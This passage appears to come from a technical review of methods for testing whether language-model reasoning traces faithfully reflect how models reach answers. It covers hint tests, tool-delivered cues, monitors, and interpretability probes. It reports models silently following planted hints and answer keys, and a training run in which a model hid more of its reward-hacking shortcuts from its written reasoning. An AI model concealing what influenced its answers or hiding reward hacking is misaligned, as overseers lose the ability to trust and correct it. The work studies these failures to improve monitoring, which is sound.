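|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Data tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
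| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The professor hint had the highest acknowledgment rate under the phrase search and the second lowest under Sonnet. If a trace contains "The professor believes it's B, but let me check", followed by an argument for B from first principles, the search counts it as an acknowledgment because it contains the phrase. Sonnet might not, because nothing in the trace indicates that the professor's opinion determined the answer. The ranking of models also changes. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the search, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%.

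With Sonnet as the judge, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. A percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the instructions to the judge.

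Some of the changed answers may also have been unrelated to the hint. The sixth hint added no text and only moved the target answer to the first position, and the model switched to that answer in 186 runs. If the model made as many accidental switches under the hint about its own earlier answer, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases for that hint, and there would have been no influence from the hint to mention in their traces.

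Young also searched the traces and the final replies separately for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young concludes that models suppress acknowledgment of the hint in their replies. That may be too strong, since the prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning whether or not it involves a hint. But a user who sees only the reply still misses the hint's influence on the answer.

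The test requires hints that influence the model's answers. The LessWrong post *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that Anthropic has said in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its new models, that such tests no longer work because the models no longer use the hints. According to the post's title, the tests still mostly work. If a model ignores the hint, step 3 leaves no cases to examine, even though the model's traces could still omit other influences.

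Even a perfect score measures only whether the model acknowledges the planted hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that always mentions the professor may still omit a patient's sex, which influenced diagnoses in experiments by Bürger and colleagues.

### Cues in emails and files

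Many current models work as agents that read emails, notes and web pages through software tools, so they may be influenced by something outside the user's message. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model can infer the user's politics from a cue. The cue appears in either the user's message or a tool call's result, and is either a plain summary or raw material such as an email chain.

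They set a stricter standard than a mention. The trace had to state an intention to tailor the answer to the user's preference. If F is the share of answers that follow the cue and V is the share of those answers whose trace states the intention, then

U = F × (1 − V)

is the share of all answers that follow the cue silently. If half the answers follow the cue and 40% of those come with a stated intention, U is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

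In all 15 models, V was lower for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The difference in V between tools and messages ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. U was higher for tools in every model, by 0.03 to 0.21. Difficulty in reading the cues doesn't fully explain these differences, because in a separate test of 11 of the models, each one correctly identified which side a cue favoured in more than 80% of cases.

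A model can follow a cue without being influenced by it. Each scenario came with cues for both sides, so a model that always took the same side would follow the cue half the time. Averaged over the models, F was between 0.43 and 0.58. Gema and colleagues excluded cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, but a model's position can also vary from run to run. Some of the silent cases could therefore be coincidences, with no intention to report. Coincidences would make up a larger share where cues have less influence, which could explain part of the gap between tools and messages.

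Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap in U between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. The narrowing in the three Qwen models was hardly an improvement, because most of it came from the models more often using cues in the user's message without mentioning them.

Gema and colleagues also measured how much the trace helps a monitor. They had GPT-5.6-Luna score how much each answer seemed tailored to the user. Given the whole exchange, including the trace, it scored a cue-following answer higher than another answer about 71–73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The trace added only one to two percentage points for cues in the user's message and no detectable amount for cues from tools. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained two to three points from the trace for both kinds of cue.

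### A penalty on the written reasoning

Training can make traces omit more. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a small training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't produce Argon or any other released model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the figures, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

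The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the traces. Counting those words alone would therefore have suggested that hacking was declining. If the solution features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80.

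Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from one pair of small runs. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

This method has an advantage over a hint test because the shortcut arises during ordinary training and leaves signs in the solution. However, it depends on recognising both the shortcut and any mention of it. A model could keep referring to shortcuts in words that the search doesn't cover, or in a private code, and the test would count those traces as not mentioning them. Nothing in the figures suggests that this happened, but anyone using a test that relies on ordinary meaning has to allow for encoded reasoning. Scores such as Paraphrasability, which measure the effect of rewording a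 trace, address that possibility more directly.

### Whether readers can follow the connections

A reader can also misunderstand a trace by misjudging which earlier sentences affect later ones. In the study by Levy and colleagues described in the first section, participants tried to identify the earlier sentence whose removal changed a later one. They chose correctly only 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

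To find the correct answers, Levy and colleagues had the model rewrite the later sentence after each deletion, always choosing its most probable token so that random variation couldn't change the result. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the removed sentence as mattering if the rating was 2 or lower and as not mattering if it was 8 or higher, and they left out cases in between. Each question gave participants the beginning of the new sentence as a hint.

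Spending more time on a question didn't help participants, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. The only clear difference was between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's. A score below chance suggests that the choice that seemed sensible was often wrong.

In the runner's problem, for example, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and one of the options was the sentence that had already given this distance. A reader might well choose that sentence, though the model could still get the distance from the question after the sentence was deleted. When the experimenters removed "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", the model instead began "So first, maybe I should find". That deletion changed what the model wrote next but may not have changed where it got the 60.

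The study therefore shows that people are poor at predicting how a deletion will change the text. It gives weaker support to Levy and colleagues' broader conclusion that models use language under very different rules from people. If a fact appears twice, deleting one copy may change nothing, even for a model that understands the sentence as a reader does. A better test of meaning would change the 60 everywhere it appears and ask participants to predict the new text. The problems were also easy enough that the models solved every one, so the results may not apply to traces that a model needs to reach the answer.

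### Shared concepts and concepts that drive the answer

Researchers can avoid relying on readers by comparing what happens inside the network with and without the trace. Qianli Wang, Yilong Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a hidden state into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature ideally corresponds to one concept, such as subtraction or Chinese place names. If r is the hidden state, the features a and the reconstructed state r̂ are

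a = σ(W₁r + b₁) and r̂ = W₂a + b₂

where training sets the weights W and b, and σ is a function that leaves most features at zero.

The experimenters ran the model twice, once on the question alone and once on the question followed by the model's trace. Each time they extracted the features at the position where the model gives its answer. For example, the features for multiplication, subtraction, the number 75 and food might be active without the trace, and those for multiplication, subtraction, 75 and checking with it. The two runs would then share three of the five features active in either run, an overlap of 0.6. The study used this measure and two others that account for how active each feature is.

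Overlap can't show whether the answer depends on the shared features. To find out, Qianli Wang and colleagues subtracted the shared features from the hidden state in the run without the trace, which gives r′, and measured how far the probability of the answer ŷ fell:

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′)

The experiments used five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and questions in math, logic and science. Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability substantially. Removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, so the shared features as a group mattered to the answer.

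But the degree of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Cases with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the two measures were unrelated. Two runs can share many features that contribute little, or a few that contribute a lot. The effect was usually largest in the middle-to-late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it differed by as much as 0.3 between neighbouring layers, so the choice of layer can change the result considerably.

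The test doesn't fully support the researchers' claim that a large Δp is evidence of a faithful trace. The measurement uses only the hidden state that follows the trace's sentences, not the sentences themselves. Both runs contain the same question, and the study includes only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without a trace, so the runs might share important features whatever the trace says. Additional checks indicated that the shared features weren't just features for the answer itself or ones that are active everywhere. Replacing the trace with one from another question would show more clearly how much of the overlap depends on what the trace says.

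Some individual features matched the text of the trace. On a logic question about Chinese folk art, automatically generated descriptions linked some of Gemma-2-9B's shared features to cultural heritage, which the trace discussed. In general, however, some features with a large effect had no counterpart in the text, which suggests that the trace omitted something. Parts of the text also matched none of the most active features. Those parts might misdescribe the computation, but they could also refer to something that the autoencoder failed to isolate.

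### Recognising unfaithful traces from hidden states

Yujing Wang, Yulan He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, follow the hidden states through the whole trace. Their system, VERITAS, translates each state into words with a method called the Jacobian lens. The logit lens treats a middle layer's state as if it were already the last layer's. The Jacobian lens first estimates how a small change in that state would affect the last layer, at the same position and at later ones:

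J_ℓ = average over positions t of Σ ∂h_L,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, summed over t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the hidden state in layer ℓ at position t, and L is the last layer. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and converting the result into token scores shows which words the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

VERITAS needs pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. It divides each trace into phases and, for every phase and layer, averages the difference between the hidden states of the faithful and unfaithful traces. The lens then finds the words closest to each average difference. In the hidden states of faithful traces, words about the question's context stayed prominent, and words about checking became more prominent later. In those of unfaithful traces, the context words faded early and words for explaining and reporting became more prominent.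 A simple classifier uses these patterns to label new traces.

The study scored the classifier by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing gives 0.5. Over five sets of questions, the classifier averaged 0.749 on traces from a Qwen3 model and 0.737 on traces from Llama 3.1. The best alternatives reached 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. On the Qwen3 traces, early answering averaged about 0.61, and a language model that just read the trace averaged about 0.58.

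The hidden states evidently contain information about the labels that a reader of the text misses. But the classifier gets about a quarter of cases wrong on this measure, which is too many to determine whether a particular trace is faithful. It also learns what counts as unfaithful from the labels, so it can reproduce any mistakes in them.

The VERITAS classifier detects internal patterns that tend to accompany unfaithful traces, without checking each sentence against the computation. In a separate analysis, Yujing Wang and colleagues compared the words with the hidden states and found that the two followed more similar courses in faithful traces, especially near the end, but this is also a correlation. If VERITAS flagged the baker's trace, the experimenter would know which layers and phases looked unusual, but would still have to change the hidden states there to learn whether the model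 had multiplied 7 by 12.

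## Combining the tests to classify a trace

Each of the tests so far covers only part of what a researcher may want to know about a trace. Removing the whole trace is a sensible first test because it takes only a few runs, while resampling every sentence can take thousands. Its result also makes later tests easier to interpret, since a rewording test means little if the model never needed the trace.

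1. State the claim. "The model needs this text", "the text describes what the model did" and "the text mentions everything that influenced the answer" can each be true without the others.
2. Fix the step size before looking at any results, and divide some traces in a second way as a check.
3. Measure the probability of the answer with and without the trace, removing the trace in more than one way.
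4. Replace the trace with irrelevant text of the same length.
5. Reword the trace without changing its meaning. Then change a number and predict the wrong answer that should follow.
6. Test single steps for necessity and sufficiency, damaging each one with the earlier steps intact and again with them damaged. Resample plans and expressions of doubt, because their effects may appear only in later text.
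7. Force an answer after every step to find where the answer settles.
8. Change details in the prompt, and check whether the trace mentions the ones that affect the answer.

The last test needs a new trace for each version of the prompt. Macar and colleagues found that a hint the model never mentions can influence its trace subtly and cumulatively, and that this influence persists after the hint is removed. An experimenter who removed the hint but kept the old trace would therefore underestimate the hint's effect.

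| Pattern of results | Class it supports | What stays undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is as likely without the trace | Decorative | Whether the trace accurately describes work done internally |
| The answer needs a trace, but irrelevant text does as well | Filler computation | What the model computes at those positions |
| Irrelevant text fails, and so does a rewording | Encoded | Whether the model uses a code or a tone, or the rewording lost a detail |
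| Irrelevant text fails, a rewording works, and a changed number gives the predicted wrong answer | Faithful working | How the model got the numbers it wrote |
| A step matters only when earlier steps are damaged | Not decorative, since the model can use it | Whether the model uses it in an ordinary run |
| A step comes after the answer has settled, and damaging it has no effect | Decorative, for this trace | Whether it would matter after a mistake |
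| An unmentioned detail of the prompt changes the answer | None, but the trace is incomplete | Whether the influence passed through the written steps |

If the third test shows no change, the fourth and fifth are unnecessary, since there is no effect for them to explain. The eighth is still worth running, because a model whose answer doesn't depend on its trace may have taken the answer from a hint.

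### Classifying the baker's six sentences

Suppose a model that is poor at mental arithmetic writes S1 to S6. It gives 75 a probability of 0.30 without the trace, 0.97 with it, 0.32 when irrelevant text replaces it, and 0.96 when it is reworded. The model therefore depends on the trace as a whole, and on its content more than its exact wording. The table gives invented results for the individual sentences.

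| Sentence | Results | Class | What stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, the plan | The model goes on to reach 75 in 95% of runs, 70% with dots instead of S1 and 94% after a rewording. A plan to add the 9 leads to 93. | Faithful working | Whether the model had the plan before writing it |
| S2, 7 × 12 = 84 | If the model answers at once, 75 has a probability of 0.90, 0.35 with dots instead of S2 and 0.89 after a rewording. Changing 84 to 94 leads to 85. | Faithful working | Whether the model multiplied or remembered the product |
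| S3, 84 − 9 = 75 | With S2 intact, S3 raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.97. With S2 damaged, S3 raises it from 0.10 to 0.80, and a rewording does the same. | Faithful working | Whether the model normally relies on S2 or S3 |
| S4, "Wait" | No effect when S3 is right. After a wrong S3, the model recovers 75 in 62 of 100 runs, 45 without S4, 54 with dots and 55 after a rewording. | Unplaced | Whether the meaning, the wording or the extra positions help |
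| S5, the check | No effect when S3 is right. After a wrong S3, the model gives 75 in 4% of immediate answers and 62% of runs with a check. If someone edits the check so that it passes, the wrong answer stays. | Faithful working | How often the model needs the check |
| S6, the conclusion | No effect if someone removes, rewords or replaces it. | Decorative | Whether the model would copy a wrong number from it |

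The tests can't classify S4. With 100 runs per condition and rates near one half, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 7 points. The gap between 62 and 45 is more than twice that, so S4 probably helps. But the results for dots and the rewording fall between those two figures, and each is compatible with either one. More runs may not make S4 classifiable. If dots stayed at 54 after thousands of runs, about half the benefit would come from the extra positions and half from the words, and the grid has no class for that mixture.

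Using forced answers alone, with a threshold of 0.10, would classify five of the six sentences as decorative, because only S2 changes the probability enough to count. The combined tests classify only one as decorative and leave one unclassified.

The labels don't cover what a trace leaves out. If the note "answer key: 57" changed a third of the answers and no trace mentioned it, the labels for this trace would still be correct, but the model's traces in general couldn't count as complete.

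### Why measures disagree

One decorative sentence and five can both be correct results for the same trace, because the two counts use different definitions. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves three choices open: what an explanation claims about the model, which comparisons test that claim, and how to combine the results. In simplified notation, they write a measure as

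F(e) = A[ℓ(ω)]

where e is the explanation and each ω compares the original input with an altered one. The function ℓ scores how well the model's response fits the claim, and A combines the scores, usually by averaging them.

They rewrote eight existing measures in this form and showed that some rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example of a refused loan shows how this can happen. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A standard method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to credit history and 2 to credit use, so a letter limited to two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit history alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors.

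The opposite happens when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, as in the "or" case that Zhao and colleagues describe for steps.

Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations that select or weigh parts of an input, so their argument applies to traces only by analogy. But a researcher testing a trace faces the same choices: whether to require that a step be necessary or sufficient, whether to delete it or change its numbers, and whether to average over steps or count a trace as faithful if any step matters. Shanklin and colleagues' formula doesn't cover tests that alter the model itself, such as erasing a step from the weights.

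Different methods can give different results on the same traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) returned to the 10,276 hint-driven answers from the earlier study and added a third method, the phrase search without the vote by language models. The search alone found acknowledgments in 74.4% of traces, more than Claude Sonnet 4 had found but fewer than the search plus vote. For the hint about a professor's opinion, 883 traces passed the search plus vote but failed with Sonnet, and only 2 did the reverse. Random errors would have been more balanced, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Young recommends reporting the range of results from several methods.

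A trace can also pass one test and fail another. Du and colleagues had a small Qwen model judge whether people in 100 anecdotes had behaved wrongly. At least one step clearly changed the probability of the answer in 58% of traces when the prompt had no hint, but in only 15% when it had one. A trace that acknowledges the hint passes the hint test even if none of its sentences, including the acknowledgment, clearly changed the answer's probability.

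Correlations between measures can be weak. In a small comparison on logic questions, Qianli Wang and colleagues found that their score based on shared internal features correlated at about 0.10 with tests that edit the text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a measure based on internal circuits. They take this as a sign that the score captures something the others miss. That may be right, but a score that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the other measures.

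A measure can rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares two models, one of which an external criterion had identified as more faithful. Removing the trace changed that model's answers less than the other model's, although a good measure of necessity should have shown a larger change.

The formula for the score seems to matter less than the choice of test. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scored the same changes to traces in three ways, and every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.67. This doesn't show that different changes to a trace would produce similar scores.

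### An information decomposition

Most measures describe either a whole trace or its steps. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose one that adds up from steps to the whole. A second language model first works out which earlier steps each step logically rests on, called its support. The studied model then predicts every step, and finally the answer, from three sets of text:

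- the question and all earlier steps, which gives p_all
- the question and the step's support, which gives p_sup
- the question alone, which gives p_q

For each token of the step, two Kullback–Leibler divergences compare these predictions, and their sums over the tokens are

D₁ = Σ D_KL(p_all ‖ p_sup) and D₂ = Σ D_KL(p_sup ‖ p_q)

D₁ measures how much the model relies on earlier text outside the stated support, and D₂ measures how much it relies on the stated support. In all three cases, the input includes the tokens already written in the step.

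In the baker's problem, suppose the answer rests on S6. The model gives 75 a probability of 0.99 from the whole trace, 0.95 from the question and S6, and 0.30 from the question alone, with the rest going to 93. Then

D₁ = 0.99 log(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 log(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.02

D₂ = 0.95 log(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.70) ≈ 0.96

with natural logarithms. The table adds invented values for the sentences.

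| Part | Support | Leads to the answer? | D₁ | D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Question only | No | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | Question only | Yes | 0.40 | 0 |
| S3 | S2 | Yes | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| S4 | S3 | No | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| S5 | S2, S3 | No | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| S6 | S3 | Yes | 0.10 | 1.24 |
| Answer | S6 | Yes | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 6.00 |

Unfaithfulness is the share of the total that comes from outside the support, here 1.00 / 7.00, or 14%. Inefficiency is the share that comes from steps that don't lead to the answer. S4 and S5 contribute 2.18, so inefficiency is 31%. S5 accounts for 24 of those 31 percentage points.

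Liu, Zhang and Lei tested the scores on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. When they gave it the answers to competition math problems and told it not to acknowledge this, unfaithfulness at the answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, while the score for the whole trace hardly changed. Giving it an outline of the solution instead raised the whole-trace score from 17.7% to 18.9% on the math problems and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that combine several facts. Asking for concise reasoning halved inefficiency on the math problems, from 35.6% to 17.7%. The scores changed in the expected directions, though some of the changes were small. Neither score consistently predicted whether an answer was correct.

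The scores' names can be misleading. S5, a check, counts as inefficient because the answer can be derived without it, but a check is useful when S3 is wrong. S2 gets an unfaithfulness score of 100% because its support contains no earlier sentence, so any reliance on S1 counts as going beyond that support. But a plan can reasonably influence the calculation that follows. The formula measures only reliance on earlier steps. If a model copied an answer key from the prompt and didn't use its trace, the copying would add nothing to D₁ or D₂, so the decomposition can't replace a test for omissions.

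It also depends on a second model to identify the support. Liu, Zhang and Lei compared three such models on the math problems. The models largely agreed on the links between steps, with scores of 0.92 to 0.95 out of 1, and the results changed little.

### Cheaper substitutes

The alternative to resampling that takes the least compute is to have a language model read the trace and pick out the steps that mattered. Du and colleagues tried four such judges. The best, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the resampling results.

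Training helped mainly with incorrect solutions. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models rated most important, 55–60% were truly consequential in incorrect solutions, compared with 8–16% in correct ones. Du and colleagues suggest that mistakes may be easier to recognise than the steps that lead to success, and that incorrect solutions often go wrong in the last sentence, which makes the location of the error easy to guess. The judges were fairly small models, and a current frontier model might do better.

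A larger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also did badly on a related task. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin and colleagues tested whether it could tell important steps from removable ones. It was right at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes trained on the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace reached at least 80%, even though the model had not yet written the later steps when it produced those states. Probe accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points when the hidden states came from a step processed without the earlier text.

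The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because the labels came from a procedure that uses the model's internal gradients to decide which steps to remove, so Nikankin and colleagues ran a control with other labels. The test was also easier than classifying an ordinary trace, because they kept only correct traces that the model needed, removed sentences that state the answer, cut everything after the point where the answer was available, and left ambiguous steps unlabelled.

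*Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, instead trains probes to predict the results of resampling. It reports that the probes reliably identify important sentences using a tiny fraction of the compute. It also argues that their success suggests the importance scores reflect real properties of the model's computation, not artifacts of the measurement. That conclusion is too strong, because a probe can also learn to predict an artifact. For example, if resampling consistently overrated expressions of doubt, a probe could predict the high scores just by detecting doubt.

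Another option is AttriCoT, which estimates how much each part of a trace affects the probability of later parts. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues describe it as a black-box method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It needs token probabilities but no access to hidden states, and the number of runs grows linearly with the number of parts.

All these methods are better for choosing which sentences to test than for deciding their class. A researcher could resample the sentences that a probe ranks highest, along with a random selection of the rest to check for sentences the probe missed.

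### When a test changes what it measures

Editing a step can change how the model uses it. *Schrödinger's CoT*, a 2026 Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues, tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 256 traces for adding three-digit numbers, written in fixed wording such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". When the researchers changed a number, the model's next result followed from the false number 39.3% of the time on average. Even at the last step, where the model just had to copy the sum, it copied a false sum only about half the time.

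These figures suggest that the model often ignores its trace, but it might instead have detected the false number and stopped relying on it. To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from 20 other additions and imposed them on runs with a false number in the second addition. Attention patterns determine how much each position draws on earlier ones.

| Attention pattern | Result follows the false number |
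|---|---|
| The model's own | 21.1% |
| From runs with a false number | 14.7% |
| From runs without errors | 73.3% |

The middle row shows that imposing a pattern doesn't by itself make the model follow the false number. In normal runs, the model apparently relies on the written number much more than the editing test suggests. A step can therefore look decorative because the edit led the model to avoid it.

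The 73.3% may not be the rate of normal use, because imposing attention is also an intervention and could force the model to use a number it would otherwise have taken from elsewhere. The result comes from one model and one step of a simple task, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern.

Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after a false number and labelled 60 of the continuations by hand. The model explicitly corrected the error in 73.3% of them. In 13.3% it gave the right answer without acknowledging the mistake, and in 10.0% it added a step that made the false number harmless. It followed the error to a wrong answer in 3.3%. A test that compares only final answers would treat the first three groups alike.

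A predicted change in the answer after a number is edited is therefore stronger evidence than no change. If an edit has no effect, resampling is a useful second test.

### What a reported share must state

A claim such as "80% of the trace is decorative" can't be compared with other results unless it comes with at least six details.

| Detail | How much it can matter |
|---|---|
| Model | In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, pairs of models had correlations of only 0.10 to 0.52 in how faithful they were across tasks and languages |
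| Task difficulty for that model | Jia and Mu found that an inserted error led to a wrong answer in 7.5% of cases on high-school psychology and 53.7% on global facts, with the same question format |
| Step size | The baker's trace was 83%, 67% or 0% decorative in the earlier example, depending on where the cuts fell |
| Intervention, and how the outcome was judged | Different instructions to the judge changed the share of cases in which Jia and Mu's models silently ignored an error from 4.0% to 89.2% |
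| Threshold | For the smallest model in Thinking Machines' replication, 59% of steps scored 0.005 or below, but 94% scored below 0.3 |
| Traces excluded | On the same math dataset, Liu, Zhang and Lei report an inefficiency of 8.4% in one analysis and 35.6% in another with a narrower set of questions |

The narrower set probably gave the higher figure because one of its prompts asked the model to expand on steps that didn't lead to the answer, which requires a trace with such steps. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three steps, so their results don't cover traces that led to wrong answers.

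Difficulty is best reported as the model's accuracy with and without a trace, since problems labelled "competition math" can be easy for one model and hard for another. Steps that the tests can't place should have their own category. For the baker's trace, a full report would list one of the six sentences as decorative and one as unplaced, and give the model's probability for 75 as 0.30 without a trace and 0.97 with one. It would also describe how the tests removed, replaced, reworded and altered single sentences, were repeated on later sentences after a wrong S3, and counted changes of at least 0.10. These results come from one trace, so they couldn't be generalised to the model's other traces.
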